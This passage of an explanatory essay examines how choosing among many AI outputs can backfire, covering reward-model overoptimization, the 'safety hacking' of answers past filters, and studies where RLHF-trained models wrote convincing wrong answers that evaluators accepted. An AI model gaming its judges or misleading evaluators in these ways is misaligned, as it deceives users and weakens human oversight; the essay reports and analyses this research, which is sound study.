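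Conflicting goals probably explain much of this. One user may have bred a face towards an alien and the next towards a dog, so their selections did not move it in a consistent direction. A user who keeps the same goal for ten rounds should do better. The Living Image Project, an earlier site, tried to combine everyone's taste by collecting 300 votes before each new generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had completed only 25 generations, and the voters had no way to coordinate on a recognisable picture.

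### Steps that look worse

Hill-climbing may stop at a local optimum, even if a much better answer lies further away. Suppose the manager has polished the maintenance plan until no rewrite improves it. A plan to move production to a smaller site might save far more, but its first draft would look worse than the polished plan because it includes the cost of the move.

In Picbreeder, good images tended to have good descendants. A top-rated image had on average 0.37 children that were also top-rated, compared with 0.09 for images in general. But most top-rated images had parents outside the top-rated group, so a user who continued only from top-rated images would have missed the starting points of most later successes.

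Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, tried to re-evolve images that Picbreeder users had evolved, this time with the finished image as an explicit objective, and failed. They argue that the algorithm was not to blame, since users had already reached those images with it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, propose as a general explanation that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The intermediate steps often don't resemble the goal, so a judge who scores resemblance discards them.

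This should limit what a user with a fixed goal can reach by small steps. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which can make large changes on request. If the manager asks for a plan built on a smaller site, the chatbot can write a complete one in a single reply, without going through a series of worse plans first. But she has to think to ask for it or find it in a fresh batch.

### When the model does not follow the request

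Revision also depends on the model doing what the user asks. Gwern had trouble with this in another illustration, for a vampire story set in a New England town where children skate on a frozen river. Almost all the images were unsuitable because Midjourney handled complex ideas badly. He repeatedly generated variations of the reasonable ones and repainted their flaws. The finished picture still doesn't make it clear that the children are skating, and he says he "ran out of gumption" before he could fix it.

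The best-known long session produced Jason Allen's Midjourney image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the fine art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (US Copyright Office, 2023) quotes Allen as saying he entered revisions and prompts "at least 624 times" to reach the first version. He then selected and cropped one "acceptable" panel of four and edited it in other software. The figure is Allen's own, and he declined to disclose the prompts.

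The Office refused to register the work because he would not exclude the parts Midjourney had generated. It reasoned that Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions, so users may need hundreds of attempts to get an image they like. The Office was concerned with who had determined the picture's expression, and a person can choose a picture from a great many outputs without having determined its expression.

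Allen later sued the Office. In his complaint, according to BluPrint, he said he spent over 110 hours on the prompts, or more than ten minutes per attempt. He also said he studied how each word and its position affected the results, and learned when Midjourney ignored parts of his instructions. He seems to have been improving the prompt more than any one picture. What he learned carried over from one attempt to the next even when he discarded the images.

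This makes his selection hard to measure. If every prompt produced four images, he saw about 2,500. Picking the best from a single batch of that size would give him at most about 10 bits and an image roughly 3.5 standard deviations above the average. If every attempt had instead been a separate best-of-four that built on the last, the limit would be over 570 bits. That is far too high, because many of his attempts must have been failed experiments. But he was also learning as he went, which a single batch doesn't allow, so 10 bits is too low, and nobody can say by how much without the prompts.

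## When does more selection start to make the chosen answer worse?

A user who keeps drawing and choosing can pass a point where apparent value goes on rising while true value falls. This is over-selection.

### The winner's curse

The highest bidder in an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value, so the winner overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-*n*. A judge's rating of an answer is its true value plus an error, and the top-rated answer usually has both a high true value and an error in its favor, such as a flaw the judge missed. The more answers the judge compares, the larger that error tends to be.

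This alone does not make extra draws harmful. Even for the earlier judge whose ratings correlated at only 0.5 with true value, the top-rated answer of a hundred was better than the top-rated answer of ten. Extra draws do harm when the largest errors fall on bad answers.

### One bad plan in a hundred

Suppose 1% of the plans the chatbot writes for the finance manager contain a trap, such as a saving that leads to a larger repair bill in the second year, and that these plans look better to her than any sound plan. She judges the other 99% perfectly, but she picks a plan with a trap whenever her batch contains one.

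The chance that a batch of *n* plans contains no trap is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for ten plans, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred. To see how this affects her results, suppose that sound plans save as much as in the earlier example (4% of costs on average, give or take a point) and that a trap raises costs by 2%.

| Plans drawn | Chance that she picks a trap | Average true saving (% of costs) |
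|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 7% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 4.8 |
| 30 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.1 |
| 300 | 95% | −1.6 |

The average saving peaks at seven plans. With thirty plans she does no better than if she had accepted the first, and with three hundred she is almost certain to raise the firm's costs. If traps were a tenth as common, the peak would be at about 48 plans.

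She is an excellent judge by most standards. Shown two random plans, she would choose the better one 98% of the time, because she goes wrong only when one of them is a trap. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove that the problem can persist however accurate a judge is on average. For any share ε of bad answers, they construct a case in which the judging programs' average errors shrink along with ε, but drawing a number of answers proportional to 1/ε makes a bad pick almost certain.

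### Why the top of the ranking decides

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe a judge by a curve *Q*(*u*), the average true value of the answers at rank *u* in the judge's ordering. (Cheng Gui, the lead author, is not the Lin Gui whose 2024 work showed that best-of-*n* is nearly optimal.) The winner of *n* draws has rank *u* with density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected true value is

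*V*(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) · *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*.

*Q* rises all the way from 0 to 1 for a judge who ranks answers correctly, but for the manager it rises only until *u* = 0.99 and then falls to −2%.

As *n* grows, the density concentrates near *u* = 1. The winner comes from the top 1/*n* of the ranking about 63% of the time, and with 64 draws it comes from the top 1% almost half the time. The result of selecting from *n* draws therefore depends mainly on whether the judge is right about the top 1/*n* of answers. Developers usually grade automated judges by their accuracy over all answers, most of which selection never picks.

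The value of one more draw follows from the same reasoning. A new answer matters only if it beats the current winner. For any given rank *u*, the current winner is below it with probability *u*ⁿ, and the new answer is above it with probability 1 − *u*. The expected gain is therefore the sum of all the rises and falls in *Q*, each weighted by *u*ⁿ(1 − *u*):

*V*(*n*+1) − *V*(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *u*ⁿ(1 − *u*) d*Q*(*u*).

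The weight is largest at *u* = *n*/(*n*+1), so whether an eleventh plan helps the manager depends mostly on whether *Q* is rising or falling around the 91st percentile.

Tests on small batches can miss this problem. Gui and colleagues prove that if two judges differ only in how they rank the top share δ of answers, their results at *n* draws differ by at most *n*·δ times the range of true values. With a trap rate of one in 100,000, the manager could test herself on batches of a hundred for a long time without noticing anything wrong. Steady improvement up to a hundred draws is therefore little evidence about what happens at ten thousand.

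### One turning point or several

Khalaf and colleagues say that hacking occurs when true value is lower at every point past some threshold than at the threshold itself, even though apparent value and KL divergence keep increasing. They call this best stopping point the hacking threshold, which is seven in the manager's case.

They also state a theorem that, as *n* grows, the expected true value changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They claim the theorem holds for any true value that is bounded and never negative. If so, the threshold would be easy to find, because the first peak would be the only one.

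That claim is too strong. Suppose *Q*(*u*) = 0.2 − 0.05*u* + 0.1*u*¹⁰ − 0.144*u*¹⁰⁰, which stays between 0 and 1. Because *u*ᵏ averages *n*/(*n*+*k*) for the best of *n* draws, the expected true value is

*V*(*n*) = 0.2 − 0.05·*n*/(*n*+1) + 0.1·*n*/(*n*+10) − 0.144·*n*/(*n*+100).

This value falls from 0.183 at one draw to 0.181 at two, rises to 0.195 at twenty, and falls to 0.169 at a hundred. A judge like this is slightly wrong about ordinary answers, right about good ones, and badly wrong about the best-looking ones.

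Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that *V* never changes direction more often than *Q*, which allows for such cases. If *Q* has a single peak, so does *V*, and a user can safely stop at the first extra draw that brings no expected gain. In the counterexample, *Q* changes direction twice, and a user who followed this rule would stop at one answer and miss the improvement from drawing up to twenty.

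### How the shape of the judge's errors matters

The earlier arithmetic on imperfect judges looked reassuring because it assumed a normal curve. Suppose apparent value is true value plus an independent error, and true value has an upper limit. An extremely high rating could then come from a very good answer with a large error or a mediocre answer with an even larger one. The rarer the even larger error is compared with the large one, the stronger the evidence that the answer is very good.

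| Distribution of errors | How many times likelier an error of 3 is than 4 | How many times likelier an error of 10 is than 11 | Best of *n* as *n* grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Gaussian) | 33 | 36,000 | Keeps improving towards the best possible answer |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off above the average |
| Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.5 | 1.4 | Returns to the average |

With normal errors, a bad answer would need an even larger error than a good one to get an extreme rating, and that error is so unlikely that the answer almost has to be good. With Laplace errors, which have longer tails, each extra unit of error lowers the probability by the same factor, so an extreme rating gives a fixed amount of evidence and the gains stop. Heavy-tailed errors, such as those from Student's *t* distribution, are occasionally enormous. An error of 101 is almost as likely as one of 100,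 so a huge rating gives almost no evidence about the answer. The highest-rated of a million draws is then little better than a random answer, even though the highest-rated of ten was better than random.

Gui and colleagues simulated judges of each type with up to 512 draws. Every judge with normal errors kept choosing better answers as the draws increased, and none with Laplace errors showed a real decline. With the heaviest-tailed judges, those with up to six degrees of freedom, the quality of the chosen answer peaked and then declined at all six levels of correlation with the truth. A higher correlation delayed the peak and made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. Judges with 30 degrees of freedom, whose errors look almost normal, were still improving at 512 draws, although mathematically their gains must eventually disappear.

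This assumes that errors are equally large for good and bad answers. If the judge is less reliable on bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make the chosen answer worse than a random pick, because the answers with the most widely varying errors get the most extreme ratings. In another set of simulations, one judge that failed this way still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, which most users would consider good.

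### The experiments that measured the peak

Every judge in the experiments below is a program, since no person could rate thousands of answers to each question. The judge is usually a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Developers use reward models both to train chatbots and to choose among their replies.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of over-selection in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because enough human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used each small model to pick the best of *n* answers and scored the picks with the large model.

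As *n* rose, the true score climbed and then fell. It followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 draws. The formula peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If a judge's curve peaked at ten draws, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about 740.

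They attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of mistake. The shortfall in α comes from ordinary noise, which removes part of the gain at every *n*. The β term probably comes from answers unlike any in the judge's training data. A reward model may learn from typical answers that longer ones are better, and then keep scoring longer answers higher long after extra length has stopped helping.

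When the judge was larger or had been trained on more comparisons, selection could go further before the chosen answer got worse. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the quality of the chosen answers peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This suggests that a user with a better chatbot starts from better answers but cannot safely push selection much further.

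Individual questions can differ a lot from the average curve. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the judge picked a sponge from ten answers, a tornado from a hundred, and a pothole from 30,000. The large reward model, which stands in for the truth, scored the pothole above the sponge, although most people would call the sponge the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect mistakes in that model.

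### How much selection a judge can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how training data affects the judge. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If a judge learned from *M* comparisons and selection may move the answers by a KL divergence of up to *K* nats, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to √min(log *M*, *K*).

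The limit from *K* holds for any judge, because no rule for choosing answers can gain more than √(2*K*) standard deviations if true values are normally distributed. For ten draws, *K* is 1.4 and the limit is 1.67, while a perfect judge gains 1.54. The limit from *M* holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the judge can at best pick the best of 2*M*, and the expected gain from doing so grows only like √(2 log 2*M*). Once *K* is well above log *M*, more selection cannot help, and it may do harm by favouring the judge's mistakes.

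Increasing the training data 500 times, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, therefore raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 37%. To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then tested each judge on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest judge, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √*M*. But plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the results are good evidence that the gain grows very slowly but weak evidence for the exact formula. They did not test human preferences.

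### How often it happens in practice

The studies by Gao and by Aouad judged one reward model against another that they treated as the truth. Gui and colleagues instead used tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct. They applied 13 reward models to public collections of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and code. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of the ranked answers was at least as accurate as an average answer. The other six combinations all involved code.

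With one of these six, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the first extra draw, so a random answer was better than a selected one at every *n* above 1. By 32 draws, accuracy had fallen 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B, despite its much larger size. The researchers found that the risk depended on the pairing of reward model and answering model, but they did not establish why the reward models scored bad programs highly.

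They also had one model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. When a reward model called Tulu scored each answer together with its problem, accuracy peaked at 64 draws, with no clear decline afterward. When it scored the answers alone, accuracy peaked at four draws and was 6.0 points lower by 256. But leaving out the problem also changed the input format. When the researchers hid the problem but kept the format, accuracy peaked at 96 draws and the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. The early peak is therefore partly, and perhaps mostly, a result of the unusual format.

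Peaks at two and four draws correspond to KL divergences of about 0.3 and 0.9 bits, while picking from ten answers produces up to 2.0 bits. If a person made the same mistakes as Eurus-RM-7B did on code, picking from ten would be too much. Such early peaks seem to be the exception. The curves of Gao and colleagues extend to 10 nats (about 14 bits), seven times the divergence from picking from ten, and where they peak depends on the judge. Ten draws is safe with most of the automated judges tested and harmful with a few, but a user who sees only the ratings cannot tell which kind of judge they have.

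### Selecting behind a safety filter

The manager might first reject any plan that fails a compliance checklist and then choose the plan with the largest saving from the rest. Many AI services work similarly: one program rejects unsafe answers and another ranks those that remain. Some unsafe answers get past the filter, and the ranking program may then rank them above safe ones. Wachi and colleagues call this safety hacking.

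In one experiment, researchers drew 256 answers from the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts meant to get harmful material out of a chatbot. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, screened the answers, and a reward model called Beaver chose one of those that passed. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen answer was unsafe. The share of chosen answers judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw per prompt to 13.4% with 256.

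An unsafe answer wins either when no safe answer passes the filter or when a safe one passes but the unsafe one gets a higher rating. The first case became less common with more draws and accounted for 1.6 percentage points at 256 draws. The second accounted for the other 11.7, so the increase came from the ranking program.

With the same answers and filter but a different reward model, Skywork instead of Beaver, the unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8% instead of rising. More selection can therefore make the result safer or less safe depending on the reward model, even when the filter makes the same mistakes. Replacing Llama Guard with another filter, ShieldGemma, produced the same pattern with a smaller overall increase.

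Wachi and colleagues ran a simulation in which 39% of answers were safe, 1% were unsafe but passed the filter, and the filter rejected the other 60%. The ranking program's errors were five times as large on the unsafe answers as on the safe ones. The share of unsafe picks rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. The effect was much smaller in the experiment with real models, probably in part because it stopped at 256 draws.

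These results apply only to independent draws. The researchers think a system that keeps steering its answers towards high ratings might amplify the filter's mistakes more, but they did not test this. A user who hill-climbs by hand is also steering answers towards high ratings.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to cap *n*, but the cap is hard to choose because the judge's ratings keep rising after the true value of the chosen answer has peaked. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes a sample of answers with both the judge's ratings and their true values, converts the ratings to ranks, and finds the *n* at which an extra draw stops helping. Someone has to establish the true values once, for example with a slower and more reliable judge. In their experiments, some automated judges were so poor that it was best not to select at all.

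Gui and colleagues tested whether a cap on *n* chosen on one half of the data still helped on the other half. If the top of the ranking looked worse than average in the first half, they capped *n* at the value that worked best in that half. Otherwise they left it at 32. Across all 65 combinations of task and reward model, this rule improved accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over always picking from 32. In the six bad combinations, the improvement was 9.2 points. Checking the top of the ranking was a good predictor of where a cap would help, but the judge's ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good.

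Another option is soft selection, which picks at random among the *n* answers but gives higher-rated ones a better chance. A setting λ controls how strongly the ratings count. At zero every answer has the same chance, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-*n*. In a test by Khalaf and colleagues where the judge was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, soft selection with the best λ achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50. Gui and colleagues compared a form of soft selection with their cap and found almost the same average gains, at 0.68 and 0.85 points overall and 9.2 points each in the six bad combinations.

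Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of answers, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and keeping the best. The developer can then smoothly adjust a single setting, the average number of draws. For a given KL divergence, this method gets almost exactly the highest apparent value possible, so the developer doesn't need to tune *n* and λ separately. The average number of draws still needs a limit, because the judge makes the same mistakes.

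Wachi and colleagues tested a method for selecting among answers that pass a safety filter. It limits how much more likely selection can make any answer, relative to its probability among the answers that passed. This puts a ceiling on the risk that does not grow with *n*, but it can't remove the unsafe answers that the filter let through. The method also spreads the choice over more answers, which is a disadvantage when the ranking program is good. With Skywork ranking 256 draws, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top-rated answer.

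The manager could use a crude version of soft selection by picking at random among her three favourite plans out of ten. In the example with a 1% chance of a trap, this cuts her risk of choosing one from 9.6% to 3.3%. Her average saving stays at about 4.8%, because avoiding traps makes up for sometimes passing over the best sound plan. If she used the same rule with a hundred plans, she would still choose a trap about a third of the time, and her average saving would drop to about 3.6%.

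## What do people select for when they pick?

Programs did the judging in the over-selection experiments, but the finance manager judges the plans herself, so the plan she ends up with depends on which flaws she notices.

Picking the best of several plans filters out flaws that people notice, but it makes flaws that improve a plan's appearance more common. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's plans have some flaw, and a user picks the one that looks best out of ten. If she always spots the flaw and ranks flawed plans below sound ones, she ends up with a flawed plan only when all ten have the flaw, which almost never happens. If she can't see the flaw and it doesn't change how the plan looks, her pick has it 5% of the time, the same as a single plan. But if the flaw makes a plan look better than every sound one, as a hidden repair bill can, her pick has it 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

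### Flaws that people miss

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accept wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a chatbot to score well with a reward model. They used two small models that are now several generations old. They paid 35 freelancers to check answers about long stories, at three minutes each, and ten computing students to check programs, at ten minutes each.

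| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model built from public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs, spending slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

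The people checking stories missed invented statistics, quotations picked to support one side, and consistent arguments with a subtle error about cause and effect. They caught the untrained model's errors more easily because it sometimes argued for answer A and then switched to B. The students usually looked first for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and then ran a few simple tests. Training made those familiar mistakes rarer and the code harder to read. Many wrong programs, including some that did worse than the untrained model's on the full set of tests, passed every test the students wrote.

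Even before training, people accepted 30% to 47% of wrong outputs, partly because the evaluators had three minutes and an average story would take about fifteen minutes to read. A user who skims ten replies is probably no more careful.

These rates limit how much a user gains by regenerating until an answer looks right. Suppose a model writes a correct program 35% of the time and the user accepts 70% of the correct ones. If she also accepts 29.6% of the wrong ones, the program she keeps is correct 56% of the time. If she accepts 47.9% of the wrong ones, this drops to 44%. Both are better than the 35% she would get by taking the first program, but regenerating more won't improve either figure, because she applies the same imperfect test to every program.

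Later work has cast doubt on how much of the increase came from ordinary training. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average length, so the model usually could not have known the right answer. The reward model never saw the story. When they reran the training, the model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter.

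They then repeated the version based on public votes, this time giving the full story to both models and using a newer model that reasoned before it answered. Correctness and the reward rose together. Putting the cuts back lowered correctness a lot, but the reward no longer rose while correctness fell, so the newer model or its reasoning must also have made a difference. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they thought this was unlikely to explain most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long texts either.

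The dispute is about why the trained models wrote convincing wrong answers. Either way, the evaluators accepted many of them, even though they could read the whole story.

### Arguments chosen to convince

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used best-of-*n* to make arguments more persuasive and then had people judge them. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. In "consultancy", one model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In "debate", two models argued for opposite answers. Each model wrote 16 versions of every argument, and GPT-4-Turbo chose the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge.

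Across 953 judgements, people chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. With no arguments, they were wrong 40% of the time, so even one-sided advice that a program had selected for persuasiveness made them more accurate on average.

The evidence on the effect of *n* itself comes from tests with a model as the judge. As *n* increased, the judge became less accurate with consultants and more accurate with debaters. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer gained more from selection than one arguing for the right answer, probably because these models already argued well for correct answers and had more room to improve at defending false ones. In a debate, the opponent could quote the passage that refuted the false claim. The gains stopped at about 16 versions.

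The curve may be different for people. Khan and colleagues also ran human tests with weaker consultants and found a smaller gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect consultants. But those consultants were different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. The ranking of the models also seemed to differ between human and model judges, which suggests that people and models find different things persuasive.

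The researchers read every transcript in which a person chose wrongly. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of the consultant. The consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that didn't. When the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, either none existed or the consultant was withholding it. In just 14% of failures, the judge went along with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

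Omissions are also hard for the manager to catch. Every line of the maintenance plan may be true, and she can approve each one without noticing that the plan leaves out repairs in the second year.

Later studies have narrowed the result about consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that some comparisons make consultancy look weaker than it is by forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse, and that debate had a smaller advantage in later tests on mathematics, coding and logic. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary chatbot use, where nobody assigns the chatbot a wrong answer. But a user who presses regenerate until she gets the answer she hoped for has, in effect, chosen which answer the chatbot defends.

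One-sided advice can also make people surer of their mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with the help of either a one-sided consultant or a debate. Among those with mainstream views who started out wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% with the consultant and 9.9% with the debate.

Users who compare drafts side by side and pick the clearest may choose an argument for a position the model does not hold. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) studied questions with no agreed answer. Models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, but their arguments for positions they did not hold got higher quality ratings in pairwise comparison, especially for clarity and relevance.

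### A program that picks what will change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on selecting for persuasion. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, and most then talked to a language model that tried to change their minds before they rated it again. To make some of the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, these models wrote at least 12 replies (20 in the third study), and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

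A program therefore chose in place of the human audience, and success was then measured by the effect on real people's opinions. With open-source models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had moved opinions by about 6 points and now moved them by about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The gain was modest for so much selection. Picking one reply from 12 adds at most 2.3 bits, and the conversations averaged seven turns, so the program may have added up to about 16 bits to each. The program chose only among replies to the same instructions, and the researchers expect that choosing across different persuasion strategies would work better.

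The gain was far smaller for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. It was indistinguishable from zero in the second study and 0.80 points in the third, or 0.63 points when the two were combined. The researchers suggest that this is because these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. This fits earlier evidence that repeated answers from widely used models vary little.

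Selecting for persuasion also reduced the share of claims that were accurate, by 2.22 percentage points in the open-source models. The main text gives no matching figure for the commercial models, where there was less persuasion to gain. Another model rated the claims for accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The abstract of the version published in *Science* keeps the general conclusion that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

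False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across their experiments, conversations with more factual claims of any kind tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else the reward model learned to recognise, or from better-chosen claims.

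This suggests that when a user picks by hand, errors can build up without anyone preferring them. If the chatbot gets more figures wrong when it writes more of them, the manager can end up with more false figures just by preferring plans full of specific ones.

### When people do the selecting themselves

None of these three experiments had people pick the best of several answers with hidden flaws. Wen's evaluators judged one output at a time, and in the other two experiments a program chose what people would see. Two practices outside the laboratory are closer to what the manager does.

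Researchers who test a hypothesis usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time. A researcher who tries ten independent analyses on data that contain no effect therefore has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one significant result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated more ordinary choices, such as choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants after looking at the results, and leaving out an experimental condition. Combining four such choices produced a false positive about 61% of the time. They recommended that authors decide in advance when to stop collecting data, and report every measure and condition they tried.

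Language models make it easier to try many analyses. A researcher can ask a chatbot for twenty ways to analyse a dataset, run them all in an afternoon and keep the one that supports her paper. The chatbot may not have searched for significance. A competent statistician might accept each analysis on its own, because the flaw lies in the nineteen she discarded, and someone who reads only the twentieth cannot find it.

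The other practice is testing many private versions of a model on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors type a prompt, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of companies could test several variants privately and withdraw scores they did not want to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

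The winner's curse applies here even if the variants are equally good. The highest of 27 scores that differ only by chance is about two standard deviations above their average. If chance variation in the votes typically moves a score by ten points, the winner would appear about 20 points better than it is. A new round of votes on the chosen variant would remove this inflation.

Voters' shared tastes carry over to a new round, so if they like long, confident answers, a variant that writes them will win again. Singh and colleagues found that access to Arena data could improve performance by up to 112% on a test built from the same kind of prompts, and concluded that developers were fitting their models to the Arena rather than improving them in general. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical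 users. That may be too strong, since voters presumably also prefer correct answers when they can recognize them.

### Asking again until the answer is yes

A manager may already know which answer she wants. Suppose she asks the chatbot whether postponing maintenance is safe, and it says yes 70% of the time when a plan is sound and 10% of the time when it isn't. A yes on the first try is seven times as likely for a sound plan as for an unsound one, so it is fairly good evidence that the plan is sound.

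If she asks up to ten times and stops at the first yes, she will almost certainly get a yes for a sound plan, and she will get one for an unsound plan 65% of the time. A yes is now only about 1.5 times as likely for a sound plan as for an unsound one. The reply, including its reasons, may be identical in both cases.

Counting the tries restores the lost information. If she asks all ten times and gets one yes, that result is about 2,800 times as likely for an unsound plan as for a sound one. The real ratio would be much smaller, because replies from one model share its mistakes and so aren't independent. But the full count is still evidence against the plan, while the single yes she would have shown the board is evidence for it.

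Arguing with the chatbot in one conversation is worse than starting afresh each time, because the user's objections reveal to the model which answer she wants. She is also less likely to notice that she is fishing for that answer, because six rounds of objections feel more like a discussion than regenerating the same question ten times does.

### Checking the winner again

The manager can reduce most of these errors by judging the chosen plan again with something that played no part in choosing it. Suppose her estimate of each plan's saving is typically off by one percentage point, and that the plans' real savings typically vary by the same amount. If sound plans save 4% on average, the best-looking of ten will appear to save 6.2% on average but will really save 5.1%. If an equally unreliable colleague estimates that plan's saving without seeing her figure, his estimate will average 5.1%,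 because his errors did not affect which plan was chosen.

Because the user checks one plan instead of ten, he can spend much longer on it. Three minutes per answer was too little for Wen's evaluators, but a user could skim ten answers for three minutes each and then spend half an hour checking the one he picks.

A second reader who sees only the same persuasive text may repeat the same mistake. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took the majority verdict. This raised its accuracy by about four percentage points in debates, where the transcript contained both sides, but slightly lowered it in consultancies. Pooling different people's verdicts helped in both formats, raising accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The researchers could not tell whether pooling made up for the judges' mistakes or for weak arguments by the models.

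A check works better when it brings in evidence that the answer's author did not choose. The manager could look at the maintenance records, or ask in a separate chat for the strongest case against the plan. The evidence on opposing arguments is encouraging but limited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), about half the human judges started with a mistaken general belief, and debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the benefit carried over.

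The programming task in Wen's study shows why a new test should also be a different kind of test. Training rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests. The students later wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen, but these were simple too, and many wrong programs passed them all. The full set, averaging 34 tests per problem, caught the errors.

How often she uses the check also matters. When 1% of plans contained a trap, she did best by stopping at seven. Suppose a maintenance engineer catches nine traps out of ten and never rejects a sound plan, and she offers him her favourites in order until he passes one. This in effect makes traps a tenth as common, so she can usefully draw about 48 plans. With a hundred plans, her risk of picking a trap falls from 63% to under 10%. With a thousand, it is back at 63%, because she is then selecting for the traps that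 the engineer misses. Because his approval has become part of how she picks, she would need another check that she hasn't yet used.

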